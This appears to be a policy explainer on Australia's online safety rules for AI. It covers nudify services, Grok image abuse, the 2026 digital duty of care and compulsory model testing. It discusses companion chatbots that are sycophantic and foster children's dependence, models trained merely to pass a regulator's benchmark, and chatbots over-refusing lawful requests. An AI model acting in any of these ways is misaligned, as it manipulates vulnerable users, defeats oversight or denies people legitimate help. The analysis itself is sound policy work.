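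### Model repositories

In November 2025 eSafety also announced a change at Hugging Face, the best-known repository of downloadable AI models. Australians had used models downloaded from platforms like it to make child exploitation material, including images of real children and of survivors of abuse. Hugging Face had also hosted models made to nudify images of people.

eSafety raised its concerns and the company changed its terms of service, without any formal warning that eSafety has reported. Account holders must now take steps to minimise the risk that people will use their uploaded models to make child exploitation or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and fails to act on it, eSafety could take enforcement action.

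The standard already required terms like these, so eSafety got the company to meet an existing duty. That is still useful, because one repository supplies models to a great many nudify sites and private users. The announcement does not include the number of models removed or accounts closed, so it is hard to tell whether the new terms have changed what people can download.

### Grok on X

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to edit photos of women and children into sexualised images. eSafety said in January that reports about Grok had risen from almost none to several within a couple of weeks. It contacted X about its safeguards and said it would use removal notices for images that met the legal threshold. X then said it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

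It is unconfirmed whether eSafety later took formal action against X, so the case is best treated as one in which a company changed its product while several governments were pressing it to. Australia's influence on that change can't be separated from that of the other governments.

Grok also shows a limit of removal notices. A notice deals with one image after someone has found and reported it, and by then a chatbot can have produced thousands more. eSafety has to use the codes and standards to require a change in the chatbot itself.

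### The person who posts a deepfake

The Federal Court has imposed a penalty over deepfakes, but on an individual rather than an AI service. In September 2025 it ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting fake sexual images of several well-known Australian women on a website. eSafety brought the case, the first of its kind in Australia, under the ban on posting intimate images without consent, which covers altered images as well as real ones.

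Rotondo had ignored a removal notice, telling eSafety that it meant nothing to him because he was not an Australian resident. The Court separately fined him for contempt after he broke its orders. He was back in Australia when eSafety took him to court, so the regulator could reach him in a way that it can't reach an anonymous poster overseas.

The case helps victims because it confirms that a person can face a large penalty for a fake image. It does little to clarify the duties of AI companies, because the Court did not have to decide whether the software's supplier should have prevented the images.

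### Enforcement abroad and the dispute with X

The best test of eSafety's reach overseas was a dispute with X that did not involve AI. On 15 April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed service in a Sydney church. eSafety considered the video class 1 material and ordered X to remove 65 posts containing it. X blocked the posts for users in Australia but left them up elsewhere.

eSafety argued that this was not enough, because Australians could still watch the video through a VPN. The Act requires a service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure removal, and eSafety said that X could easily delete the posts everywhere. The Federal Court first granted a temporary injunction, then on 13 May Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend it.

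The judge accepted that X could reasonably choose to delete the posts. But he did not think Parliament had meant the phrase to require this, since eSafety would then be deciding what people in every other country could see. Courts generally avoid reading a law in a way that interferes so much with other countries' affairs. There was also evidence that an American court was very unlikely to enforce the order.

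eSafety dropped the case in June 2024, so there was never a final ruling. Kennett's reasoning is still the best guide to how a court would treat a similar notice. It concerned removal notices, and a court might read the wording of a code or standard differently, though those rules too protect only people in Australia.

For an AI service, the practical result is geoblocking, which means refusing users whose internet address appears to be in Australia. How much this achieves depends on who might cause the harm:

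- A student who wants to nudify a classmate on impulse may give up when the site does not load. Geoblocking is probably most useful here.
- A determined user can turn on a VPN, as Chub AI suggested to the Australians it had blocked.
- Someone overseas can still make a fake nude of an Australian and post it where Australians will see it. Geoblocking the generator does nothing for that victim.

Penalties are also difficult to collect abroad. Courts in many countries will not enforce another government's fines, so a provider with no staff, property or bank account in Australia could ignore the judgment. Losing access to search results, app stores and payment companies would be harder to ignore. In June 2026 eSafety said it was examining whether app stores and search engines were meeting their own duties over nudify services.

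### The new notices in the 2026 Act

Schedule 1 of the law Parliament passed in November 2026 gives eSafety more power over these intermediaries. In the Australian Government's September draft, the schedule starts the day after royal assent. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that the powers are now in effect. If so, the Governor-General has given assent and the 12-month wait for the duty of care has begun, though the exact date is unconfirmed.

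The draft makes three main changes:

| Subject | Before Schedule 1 | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Apps and websites for fake nudes | eSafety acts against the service, or against particular material | It can order an app store or search engine to remove the app, links to it, or advertising for it, within 24 hours |
| Cyberbullying of children and serious abuse of adults | The victim complains to the service, which has 48 hours to act before eSafety can order removal | The service has 24 hours |
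| Links in search results | eSafety can order deletion of links to class 1 material | It can also order deletion of links to cyberbullying, intimate images and abuse of adults |

To issue a fake nude notice, eSafety needs reasonable grounds to believe that an app or website was designed mainly to generate fake nudes, or that people mainly use it for that. It does not have to find the operator or prove that anyone has made an illegal image. The notice goes to a company such as Apple or Google, which has a business in Australia to protect and is far more likely to obey than an anonymous operator in another country.

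Because of the word "mainly", the power doesn't cover a general image generator that people sometimes use to undress photos, even if it is so popular that it makes more fake nudes than any specialist app. The power almost certainly wouldn't cover Grok. A nudify service that calls itself a photo editor could still be covered because of how people use it, but the operator holds the best evidence of that use.

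A model file in a repository is another problem, because it is neither an app nor a website. The notices also do not make it illegal to run a nudify service, so anyone who already has the address can still visit it.

The shorter complaint period matters most when material is spreading through a school. Under the draft, eSafety can waive the complaint requirement if the service has no working complaints system or if complaining would create a foreseeable risk of further harm. The victim also does not have to complain again if someone reposts the material within six months of a removal notice. A cropped copy or a screenshot counts as a repost, which closes an easy loophole in the old rule. Intimate images, including deepfakes, never required a prior complaint to the service.

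**Link deletion** is a fallback for when a website will not cooperate. eSafety must first give a removal notice for the material, and must withdraw the deletion notice once the site complies. Until then, the image stays online, but a search for the victim's name should no longer lead to it, which may matter nearly as much as removal to someone applying for a job.

The draft sets a maximum penalty of 6,000 penalty units for ignoring a notice to remove a fake nude or delete a link, which is A$10.92 million for a company at the current unit value. Each further day of delay can count as a separate contravention. The final amounts may be higher, because the Senate committee's November report lists "increased penalties" among the bill's takedown provisions, and Telecompaper reports higher penalties for ignoring removal notices.

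Telecompaper also mentions "blocking notices" for nudify services, which the draft's fake nude provisions do not contain. This may be a loose description of removing links, or Parliament may have added a power to block the websites. Unlike removing links, a block by internet providers would also stop people who already know a site's address.

### Does enforcement deter anyone?

eSafety can clearly change the behaviour of a service that it singles out. The Argentina-based provider ignored a polite approach but gave way to a formal direction, even though collecting a penalty from it would have been difficult. The threat of losing its place in search results may have counted for more than the fine, because eSafety made both threats at once.

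The evidence that these cases deter other companies is much weaker. In September 2025 the Commissioner said that the first warning would deter others, but eight months later eSafety had to act against another popular service that had no age checks. Australian traffic to that service had risen sharply over the previous six months, during which the three UK-run services withdrew. Some of their users may have moved to it, but eSafety does not say so, and general growth in nudify tools could also explain the rise.

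Reports of abuse also do not show whether enforcement has worked. Before the first warning, reports from under-18s of altered images had more than doubled in 18 months. In October 2026 eSafety was still describing a growing number of incidents in which teenage boys made sexualised deepfakes of girls. The number might have grown faster without enforcement, and new reporting systems in schools may have revealed more cases.

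eSafety has shown that it will sue a large foreign technology company. Dundas Lawyers' *Internet law* reports a Federal Court case against the messaging service Telegram over its alleged failure to detect and remove pro-terror material. A large penalty there would make the threat more credible to AI companies, particularly those with money and customers in Australia. It would probably mean less to a nudify operator who can sell the website and start another.

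eSafety could show more clearly whether enforcement reduces use by publishing the total monthly visits to all known nudify services before and after each case. It already quotes monthly visits for the services it acts against. A fall in the total would indicate that enforcement was reducing use. If the total stayed level while one site replaced another, eSafety would have more reason to concentrate on the search engines, app stores and repositories that lead people to these services.

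## What will the digital duty of care change?

The digital duty of care will require AI companies to find and reduce the risks of their own products. The present rules mostly list duties for each type of service and material. The new duty covers some harms that those rules miss, including a child's emotional dependence on a chatbot. It also brings larger penalties and lets users sue. But some specific duties, such as marking images as AI-generated, may disappear when the current codes and standards end.

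None of this binds companies yet, since the September draft starts the duty 12 months after royal assent.

### From the statutory review to the Act

The law came from an independent review of the Online Safety Act. According to the Office of Impact Analysis, the reviewers found that Australians still faced "significant and emerging harms" online. The Australian Government says one of their key recommendations was a duty on services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The government consulted on the proposal from late 2025, responded to the review in April 2026 and set out its approach in an issues paper that May.

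The wording changed considerably between the September draft and the final vote:

| Version | What was new |
|---|---|
| September draft | A duty to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable"; the minister could add to the lists of harms |
| Bill that the House passed on 28 October | A duty to take "appropriate action"; no ministerial power to add harms; exclusions for material such as journalism; a provision on emotional dependence on chatbots |
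| Bill that Parliament passed on 25 November | Fines of up to 5% of global revenue; a right for users to sue |

The Greens demanded the last two changes in exchange for their votes in the Senate. The draft is still the fullest guide to how the duty works, but details that appear only there may have since been dropped.

### What companies must do

Under the Australian Government's draft, a "safe online environment" has three parts:

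- Everyone in Australia has protection from seriously harmful material and conduct.
- Children also have protection from material and conduct that is harmful to them, and from harmful design features.
- On social media, features with "negative behavioural impacts" do not operate for under-16s.

The draft required companies to ensure this environment as far as was "reasonably practicable". A company would first weigh how likely and how serious the harm was, what it knew or should have known, and what it could do about the risk. It would then consider the cost and the effect on privacy, including whether either was "grossly disproportionate to the risk".

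This test favours safety. Suppose a tool that detects messages about suicide would cost a companion app's owner A$300,000 a year. If many teenagers talk to the app about hurting themselves, the company could not refuse the tool just because it would reduce profits, though the owner of a tiny app for planning dinner parties probably could.

The later bill required "appropriate action" instead, and Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) uses the same phrase for the law that passed. The Senate committee's November report has headings on privacy and cost as matters to take into account, so both probably still count. The change of wording still matters because "appropriate" is a less familiar test than "reasonably practicable". Australian workplace safety law has long used the latter, which would have given companies and judges some precedents.

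Enforcement would be more direct than under the codes. The draft sets a penalty for failing the duty itself, so eSafety could sue a chatbot company without first directing it to comply. eSafety could still give a warning or a "remedial direction", which orders a company to take specified steps.

### The harms on the two lists

The draft drops the link to film classification and lists harms directly. One list is for everyone and the other is for children. For AI services, the effect varies by subject:

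| Subject | Present codes and standards | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging suicide or self-harm | Mainly restricted for children; the most serious instructions are class 1 | Services must protect everyone |
| Pornography | Restricted for children, with a separate category for explicit text | Restricted for children, with no definition of the word |
| Realistic gore | Restricted for children | Not on either list by name |
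| Encouraging eating disorders | Restricted for children | The same |
| Promoting hostility towards women | No category of its own | Restricted for children |

The change in the first row is substantial for general assistants. A company that now concentrates on protecting teenagers from encouragement to self-harm would have to protect adults too.

Other rows show what the classification scheme did well. Its detailed categories made it fairly clear that a chatbot's explicit story counted as age-restricted material. It is less clear whether a story without pictures is "pornography". An image generator's realistic picture of a murder would be covered only if it could seriously harm a child, or if it went beyond depicting violence, for example by encouraging it.

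The draft also covers two kinds of AI harm that older laws can miss. The first is harm from conduct that no user engaged in, which should include a chatbot's own behaviour. The second is harm to people who don't use the service, such as a girl whose classmates use an app to make a fake nude of her.

The draft's lists do not include fake nudes, but The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026), an explainer from the Australia Institute think tank, includes them among the seriously harmful material in the later bill. If the final law kept this, a general image generator would have a duty to prevent fake nudes of adults as well as children, which the present standard on unlawful material does not clearly require.

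The later bill also excludes some material from the duty. The Point gives the examples of material connected with court proceedings, journalism, entertainment, academic research, and public health or harm reduction. A rule against encouraging drug use should therefore not apply to advice on avoiding an overdose. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a chatbot's paraphrase of a news report, because the paraphrase may no longer be journalism.

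### Design features and user controls

The draft lists five design features, mostly familiar from social media: personalised recommendations, endless feeds, counts of views or followers, posts that expire, and features that work only for people who are logged in.

Some of the definitions might also cover chatbots. A recommendation feature is defined as one that selects and displays material using information about the user's account, which is close to what a chatbot does when it remembers past conversations. One kind of endless feed is defined as adding material "in response to the end-user's input". A chatbot does this with every message, although few people would call a chat a feed.

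The ban on these features for under-16s covers only social media services, so it would not automatically cover a chatbot that has them. But the draft lets the minister determine that another online service counts as social media for this purpose. She could try to use that power on a companion app that recommends new characters to children. Even without such a decision, a chatbot's daily streaks or notifications with pleas to return could count as design features that the company must manage, because the list of features is open-ended.

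The minister could also require services to offer "user empowerment tools", which let people control how features work. Information Age reports that users will be able to opt out of addictive features. On a chatbot, a similar control might turn off memory or stop a character from sending messages first.

Such controls help people who look for them. An academic quoted in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* argued that the safer setting should be the default. This is the stronger approach for companion apps because a child attached to a character is unlikely to look for a way to make it less engaging.

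### Written risk assessments

Under the draft, every provider must assess its service's risks in writing at least once a year, unless the minister exempts it. It must also do so before any change that "could introduce new or additional risks". Failing to do an assessment would breach the duty even if nobody came to harm.

Suppose a companion app plans to add voice calls. Its assessment would have to:

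1. Identify the foreseeable risks, such as children staying up late on calls, and the people they might affect.
2. Identify what causes each risk, such as a voice that sounds hurt when the user hangs up.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe each risk is.
4. Record what the company will do, such as ending children's calls after 30 minutes.
5. Record how well it expects this to work, why it expects so, and for how long.
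6. Set a time to review whether the measures worked.

The fifth step is the most demanding because the company must give an expected result and a basis for it, not just say that it has a filter. If the time limit later has no effect, eSafety can compare that result with the prediction. Companies would have to keep assessments for six years and give them to eSafety within 30 days of a request.

AI companies would probably do these assessments more often than other businesses. The current standard requires high-impact AI services to assess risk only before a "material change" that could increase it. The draft has no such threshold, and a new model could introduce risks even if the app looks the same. A company that updates its model every month might need 12 assessments a year, though it could presumably reuse most of the previous one and revise the parts that had changed.

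eSafety could set the form of the assessments and the benchmarks that companies must use. Without common benchmarks, one company might measure harmful replies per conversation and another per user, and the two assessments would be hard to compare.

### Private conversations

The draft's duty requires no action on lawful communications "occurring in private solely between consenting adults". This exception covers two adults who exchange explicit messages on a messaging app, but not an adult who exchanges them with a chatbot, because only one of the parties is an adult person. The chatbot conversation may still be lawful and off the list of serious harms, but the company cannot use this exception to avoid looking at it.

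The exception is also hard to apply to encrypted messages, because a service that cannot read a conversation cannot tell whether both people are adults or whether what they say is lawful.

In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) warned that the bill could push companies to weaken encryption. They work for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that promotes innovation. Their concern has some basis. The current standards excuse a company from using any detection system that would create a systemic weakness, and that protection would end with the standards. The draft's duty contains no equally specific protection. It lists privacy as one of the matters to weigh, which lets companies argue against scanning messages but doesn't guarantee that they would be excused from it.

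### Chatbots that encourage a child's dependence

The most direct new rule for AI comes from an amendment by Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House. The government accepted it after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed alarm about people who consider a chatbot their best friend.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), a blog post, quotes the wording from the Guardian. An AI chatbot's material or conduct is covered if it meets both of these conditions:

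- It "simulates emotional intimacy".
- It "encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships".

Bot Mutiny describes this as a requirement to ban such material. Telecompaper describes it as a requirement to protect children from it, which fits the duty's structure better. The amendment adds to the definition of harm, and a company must take appropriate action against that harm, so one bad conversation would not automatically put it in breach. This is the House's wording, and it is not yet confirmed that the Senate left it unchanged.

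Both conditions are vague. A chatbot that writes "I'm so glad you told me" sounds warm, but it may not be simulating intimacy. "Dependence" could mean anything from using the app every day to being unable to cope without it. But the second condition is narrower than a rule against attachment, because it covers only chatbots that encourage users to depend on them in place of other people. The word "fosters" suggests the company need not have intended this.

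Three products show how the conditions might apply:

| Product used by a 14-year-old | Simulates emotional intimacy? | Encourages dependence in place of people? |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutor that praises progress and counts daily streaks | Probably not | No; a streak encourages practice |
| Companion that plays a girlfriend | Yes | Yes, if it discourages the child from seeing friends; uncertain if it does not |
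| Mental health chatbot that remembers past worries and offers comfort | Possibly | Not if it regularly helps the child turn to other people |

**The tutor** is the easiest case. A child may depend on it to pass algebra, but relying on it this way does not replace a human relationship. This could change if the company gave the tutor a personality that confided in the child and said it was lonely between lessons.

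**The companion** almost always meets the first condition, because simulated intimacy is the product. UTS (2026), a March commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, describes companions as highly affirming and sycophantic, and as developing relationships that resemble human connection. It is less clear whether an affectionate character fosters dependence just by being pleasant and always available. If it does, the amendment comes close to an age limit for companion apps. If the chatbot must do more, such as beg the child not to leave, a company could comply by removing those tactics. The second reading is better supported, because Parliament included a separate condition about dependence and did not bar children from chatbots.

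**The mental health chatbot** is the case where a mistake would do the most harm. A child who cannot talk to anyone at home may need something that responds warmly, and a company worried about the amendment might make its chatbot colder or refuse to serve children at all. It would be safer to keep the chatbot warm and design it to direct the child to other people, for example by helping the child plan what to say to an aunt or a school counsellor. The exclusion for public health material might also protect some of the chatbot's advice, but it is less clear that the exclusion would protect its relationship with the child.

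General assistants may matter more than any of these products, because many more children use them. UTS notes that one in five children who had used an AI assistant or companion consulted it daily about health, feelings or problems in their lives. The amendment's quoted wording could apply to an assistant that starts acting like a best friend, because it is not limited to companion apps.

A company also has to know which users are children. It could check ages and give adults a more intimate version, or apply the safer behaviour to everyone. The Senate committee's report lists "age assurance and access control measures" among the bill's main provisions, and Johnson and Ambrose say the measures are meant to keep children away from adult content. It is unconfirmed whether they also apply to emotional dependence.

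### Fines and the right to sue

The draft set the maximum penalty for breaching the duty at 60,000 penalty units for an individual and the usual five times that for a company. At A$364 a unit, the maximum for a company is A$109.2 million, twice the current maximum under the codes and standards. The draft also doubled the penalty for breaching the under-16 social media rule to the same amount.

The Greens' amendments raised the limit for breaching the duty to 5% of global revenue. Press accounts differ on how the two figures fit together. ABC News reports that the maximum rose from A$109 million to 5% of revenue, while Information Age reports A$109 million "or" up to 5%. The difference matters for small AI companies:

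| Company's yearly global revenue | 5% of revenue | Maximum if the higher figure applies |
|---|---|---|
| A$20 million | A$1 million | A$109.2 million |
| A$2.184 billion | A$109.2 million | A$109.2 million |
| A$40 billion | A$2 billion | A$2 billion |

If the percentage replaced the fixed amount, a small companion app could face a lower maximum than it does today. Parliament is unlikely to have wanted that, so the maximum is more plausibly the higher of the two figures. Companies should check the Act before relying on either interpretation.

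Users will also be able to claim damages without waiting for eSafety to act. Information Age reports that the right covers harm from AI as well as from social media. This could help a family whose complaint is serious but involves too few people for a regulator to make it a priority.

Published accounts of the right do not specify what a claimant must prove. Causation is likely to be difficult to show, because a teenager who became depressed while using a chatbot may have had many other troubles. But a chatbot conversation may survive word for word, which would let a parent show a court that the chatbot told a child to stop confiding in friends. In a case about a social media feed, reconstructing everything that an algorithm showed the child over several months is harder.

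Johnson and Ambrose warned in October, before the Greens' deal, that a right to sue would lead to frivolous lawsuits. Defending even a weak claim costs money, and a start-up has less of it than Meta. But a few successful claims could change an industry faster than a regulator can. In March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed platforms that were dangerous for young people, and Meta later agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims by several American states. The verdict is the closer comparison for Australia, because the settlement was with governments, not individual users.

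### Which AI duties would disappear?

Under the draft, the codes, the standards and the Basic Online Safety Expectations would end on the day the duty starts. The general duty would replace much of what they require, but not all of it:

| Present duty | What the draft's duty would require |
|---|---|
| Prevent child exploitation and pro-terror outputs | Much the same, through the duty to protect everyone from serious harm |
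| Test models for misuse and fix weaknesses | Assess risks, take effective measures and review them |
| Check ages or block age-restricted material | Protect children from harmful material; the later bill added age-assurance measures |
| Scan training data, prompts and outputs for child abuse material | Scanning only if it is needed to meet the general duty |
| Mark outputs as AI-generated | Nothing specific |
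| Report newly generated abuse images to an expert body | Nothing specific |
| Show a helpline for searches about self-harm | Nothing specific |
| Run a yearly safety development program, for the largest services | Nothing specific |
| Make uploaders to model repositories agree to reduce misuse | Nothing specific |

The clearest loss is the marking of AI-generated content. An unmarked picture of a sunset harms nobody, so it is hard to argue that a general duty to prevent harm requires a marker on it. But marking only works well if companies mark everything, because people cannot infer much from a missing marker when half the image generators don't use one.

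The duty to report new abuse images is also hard to derive from a general duty of care. A company could remove an image, close the account and decide that it had made its service safe, without reporting the image. The police would then not receive information that might identify a child or an offender.

eSafety would have some ways to restore these rules. It could publish guidelines recommending that companies mark their outputs and report new images, but guidelines are advice. It could direct a particular company to do these things, but only if it reasonably believed that the company had failed its duty or was failing it. Its power to set binding requirements for risk assessments could make companies explain why they do not mark their outputs. That is some pressure, but it is weaker than the present rule.

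The final Act's transitional provisions may keep some of these duties in force for longer, but this is unconfirmed. If they do not, the government has about a year to replace the duties it wants to keep. Losing the others may be reasonable. The tiers in the present code are vague, and few people would miss the different rules for the same chatbot in a search page and in its own app. The duties to mark and report are the best candidates for a new law because they are simple and easy to check.

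### Would the duty restrict lawful speech?

Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the bill "a blank check for political censorship". The American ambassador, David Brat, argued that vaguely defined harms and very large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. ABC News reports both objections and Albanese's reply that the law makes technology companies responsible for a safer online environment.

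Albanese's reply does not answer the ambassador's point about what companies will do with that responsibility. A company that risks 5% of its revenue by leaving something up, and little by removing it, has a reason to remove lawful material too. Companies can do this more easily with chatbots, because a refusal happens in private and there is no author to complain about a removed post.

The draft's wording gave some grounds for concern because seriously harmful material includes anything that "encourages, promotes, incites or provides instruction for" a criminal offence, even a minor one. A chatbot's help in planning an unlawful but peaceful climate sit-in could therefore count. The rule applies to adults as well as children.

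The exclusions in the later bill are a partial remedy. They should protect a news report about the sit-in, and perhaps a historian's account of similar protests, but it is less clear that they protect the protesters' own request for help. Even where an exclusion applies, it only means that a company has no duty to suppress the material, so a cautious company can still suppress it.

Most of the harms the law lists are things like child abuse, threats and terrorism, and a court would decide whether to impose a penalty, so calling the law a blank cheque is an exaggeration. The more realistic danger is over-blocking on sensitive subjects, which is already a risk under the present codes. Johnson and Ambrose cite mental health, suicide, eating disorders and sexuality as examples.

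### How much power does the minister have?

In *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the Liberal Party objected that the September draft gave the communications minister too much power. The draft would have let her add new kinds of harmful material by legislative instrument. The Point reports that the government removed this power after a public backlash, so any addition to the lists now needs an amendment to the Act.

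That answers the main part of the objection. The draft also let the minister exempt services, specify user controls and add to the design features that count as having negative effects. The Senate committee's report still discusses her power over user controls. These powers affect speech less directly than a power to define harm.

The change makes it harder to respond to new harms from AI, because the minister can no longer add them to the list and chatbots develop new behaviour faster than Parliament usually passes laws. The child list has a catch-all for anything else that may seriously harm a child, so eSafety could act on a new danger to children without waiting for a new law. There seems to be no equivalent for adults.

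### Is the duty too vague, or too narrow?

The catch-all makes the law flexible but also vague. Senator Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, complained of "undefined concepts of harm", according to Information Age. Johnson and Ambrose object that companies would have to decide what is suitable for children, although a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old have different needs. They also see little scientific evidence against the design features the bill singles out.

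But they concede that the bill is more specific than some versions of the proposed Kids Online Safety Act in the United States. The risk assessments also help, because they give a company a record of its reasoning to show eSafety or a court. Guidelines could reduce the uncertainty further if eSafety publishes them well before the duty starts. For example, a company building a companion app needs to know whether a character may tell a 15-year-old that it missed them.

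Other critics think the duty leaves out too much. UTS (2026) pointed out in a September commentary that the draft treated safety as protection from harmful content and conduct. Its risk assessments were therefore unlikely in practice to cover threats to democracy, elections, media freedom or freedom of expression, even though the wording on foreseeable risks was broad.

The draft's two lists of harms leave a gap for AI. A chatbot that confidently gave thousands of voters the wrong election date might cause no harm on either list. Neither list explicitly includes racist propaganda that stops short of threats, harassment or encouragement of crime. But adding political misinformation to the duty would make the free speech objection much stronger, because companies would have to judge which political claims were false. UTS thought such an extension very unlikely because conservative parties already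 opposed the narrower version on free speech grounds.

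## Do these rules change how AI models are tested?

Australia's rules make some tests compulsory. A high-impact generative AI service must regularly test its models for child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, and some services must also test for material unsuitable for children. But the rules don't set a method, a schedule or a pass mark, and several large developers had promised similar tests before the rules existed. Tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, are mostly the responsibility of other bodies.

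The testing duties are already binding. Under the September draft of the duty of care, they would end 12 months after royal assent, and companies' own risk assessments would largely replace them.

### What a company must test for

The eSafety Commissioner's standard on unlawful material requires a high-impact service to "regularly review and test models" for the risk that people will use them to generate child exploitation or pro-terror material. The service must then promptly adjust the models and add safeguards to reduce "misuse and unintentional use".

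Because of the words "unintentional use", a company should test ordinary requests as well as malicious ones. A model trained on bad data might produce something harmful that the user never asked for.

The standard does not mention red-teaming, but a company can hardly test for misuse without having someone try to get past its safeguards. The standard also does not define "regularly", but a company that releases a new model every month and tests once a year would struggle to defend that schedule.

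The testing duty does not cover drug recipes or violence unrelated to terrorism, although the terms of use must ban the most serious material of both kinds. The Age-Restricted Material Code adds tests for pornography, self-harm and violence, but only for moderate-risk services that block this material instead of checking users' ages.

### How many tests are enough?

Some companies have a reason to test even before these duties apply to them, because a service leaves the high-impact category if it is very unlikely to generate high-impact material. The eSafety Commissioner expects companies to assess the service "as it is provided to end-users", which means testing the finished product with its filters on, not just the underlying model.

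It takes a great many tests to show that a failure is very unlikely. If a company makes *n* independent attempts and none gets through, it can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*:

- After 3,000 failed attempts, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.
- After 300,000 failed attempts, it is probably below 1 in 100,000.

Software can make 300,000 attempts in a week, which a small team can't do by hand. But the results apply only to the kinds of attempt the software imitates, and users will think of others.

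### When does a model update trigger new checks?

The duty of regular testing applies whether or not the model changes. An update that is a material change also needs a risk assessment first, unless it "will not increase the risk". On this wording, an honest belief that the update is safe is not enough if that belief turns out to be wrong.

A provider that switches its image service to a more capable model can only tell whether the new model is riskier by running the same tests on both, so in practice it has to test the new model before launching it.

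However, it might not have to tell eSafety about the switch, because the duty to notify covers a new "feature or function", and a better model with the same interface is arguably neither.

Small updates are harder to judge. Ten minor changes might each seem harmless but together make a model much easier to misuse. A sensible precaution would be to compare each version with the last one the company fully assessed, not just with the previous version.

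### Does the duty bind the developer or the deployer?

The testing duty applies to the company that provides the service to the public. If a start-up builds a high-impact image app on a laboratory's model, the start-up must do the testing. The laboratory, as an enterprise service, has no duty to test.

Developers that supply other businesses still have a few duties when people in Australia use their services. They must assess the risk before making a material change that could increase it, and notify eSafety of new features that significantly raise the risk of high-impact material. eSafety can also demand their latest risk assessment.

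A start-up that uses another company's model usually can't retrain it, but it can add filters or change supplier. The standard makes allowances for companies that lack control over their models, but that is a poor reason not to test at all, since anyone can send prompts and examine the responses.

This divides the work inefficiently. A hundred apps might each have to look for the same weakness in the same model, while the developer that could fix it for all of them has no duty to look for it. App makers can ask for test results in their contracts, but a small company has little influence over a large developer.

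### Testing for material that is illegal to make

If a test gets a model to produce child abuse material, the output is illegal. In the explanatory statement to the standard, the eSafety Commissioner notes that Australian law "does not permit the generation, access or distribution of such material". The standard's definition of this material includes written descriptions, so testers need to be careful even about how they word a prompt.

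The standard gives testers no immunity, and a duty to test does not by itself override the criminal law. As it stood in 2025, the federal Criminal Code had several defences that might help:

- One covers conduct of public benefit, which includes monitoring compliance with a law. A company could argue that it was checking its own compliance with the standard.
- The public benefit defence also covers scientific research, if the minister has approved it in writing.
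- Another covers people who act in good faith to help eSafety, or to develop content filters under certain industry arrangements.

None of these defences mentions AI testing, and the states and territories have their own offences. A company should therefore get legal advice, and preferably talk to the police, before running any test that might produce this material. An explicit defence for authorised testers would be clearer, and the UK government proposed one in November 2025.

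The duty of care could also change this position. The Australian Government's September draft repeals the codes and standards, and the same schedule amends the Criminal Code. Anyone relying on a defence linked to those rules would need to check whether the final Act keeps it.

To avoid making illegal material, testers can use substitutes:

- **Adult pornography.** A model that can't make any explicit image is less likely to make an illegal one. This test also helps a company classify its service, because the ability to produce X18+ material can put a service in the high-impact category.
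- **The prompt filter alone.** Testers can disconnect the filter from the generator and see which requests it blocks, so a failure does not produce an image.
- **A pretend child.** A tester can tell a chatbot that they are 14, begin a harmless romantic conversation and see whether the chatbot declines. The tester stops at the first sign of failure.
- **Training data.** An expert body can compare the data with its records of known abuse images.

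Each substitute has limits. A model that refuses to make explicit images might still make exploitative pictures of children that are not explicit. A filter can block every request on a test list but miss slang that appears later. Deleting outputs automatically would spare staff from seeing them, but it would not solve the legal problem, because the model would already have generated the material.

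### Tests by outsiders

Anyone can test a public chatbot by opening an account, but outsiders can't see how often it fails with other users or which safeguards the company has tried and abandoned.

The new Act may give researchers more access to data. The law firm Lander & Rogers lists data access arrangements for "approved researchers" among the September draft's main changes. The draft also defines "Australian university", which suggests that approval may depend on a university connection. A company that broke the data access rules could receive an infringement notice for 600 penalty units, or A$218,400 at the current value.

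What data a chatbot company should share is less obvious. Much of what researchers study on social media is public, while conversations with a chatbot are private and often intimate. Researchers could use totals, such as the number of self-harm conversations in which the chatbot offered a helpline, to answer many questions without exposing anyone.

The draft also has a provision on "sock puppet identities", a term that usually means invented people with their own accounts. A researcher could pose as a lonely 13-year-old, talk to a companion app for a month and record whether it discourages the child from seeing friends. This could reveal problems that testing with single prompts would not, because dependence develops slowly. Many services ban false personal details, so without legal protection the researcher might lose the account halfway through.

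The Senate committee's November report covers these identities under research and data access, separately from eSafety's investigative powers. This suggests the provision is mainly for researchers. It is unconfirmed whether eSafety could also use them, or whether the final Act kept the draft's wording.

Another part of the draft could affect testing more, by letting eSafety order a company to report its "performance against specified standards, benchmarks or other metrics" for periods of six months to two years. eSafety could give every companion app the same test and publish the results side by side, which the present standard does not provide for. The main danger is that companies would train their models to pass that test without making them safer in general, so eSafety would need to keep some of the questions secret.

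The companies would still run these tests themselves. The draft lets eSafety demand documents and question people under oath, but not run its own tests inside a company's systems. Telecompaper reports that in November 2026 Commissioner Inman Grant called for regulators to have testing powers of this kind and more technical skill.

The companion app inquiry supports her case, because the four companies described their filters but gave eSafety little evidence of how well they worked. But inspection would require engineers who could keep up with the laboratories, and giving eSafety access to unreleased models and users' conversations would create security and privacy risks. Independent testers supervised by eSafety might be a reasonable compromise.

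### Have developers changed their tests because of Australia?

The changes most clearly linked to Australia, such as Hugging Face's new terms and the nudify services' blocks on Australian users, are not changes to testing.

Some large developers had promised to test their models for child abuse material before the standard required it. In April 2024, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta voluntarily committed to child safety principles written by two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The principles included repeatedly stress-testing models during development. eSafety made its standard two months later, which turned that commitment into a legal duty for these companies. eSafety's guidance now refers companies to the report that sets out the principles.

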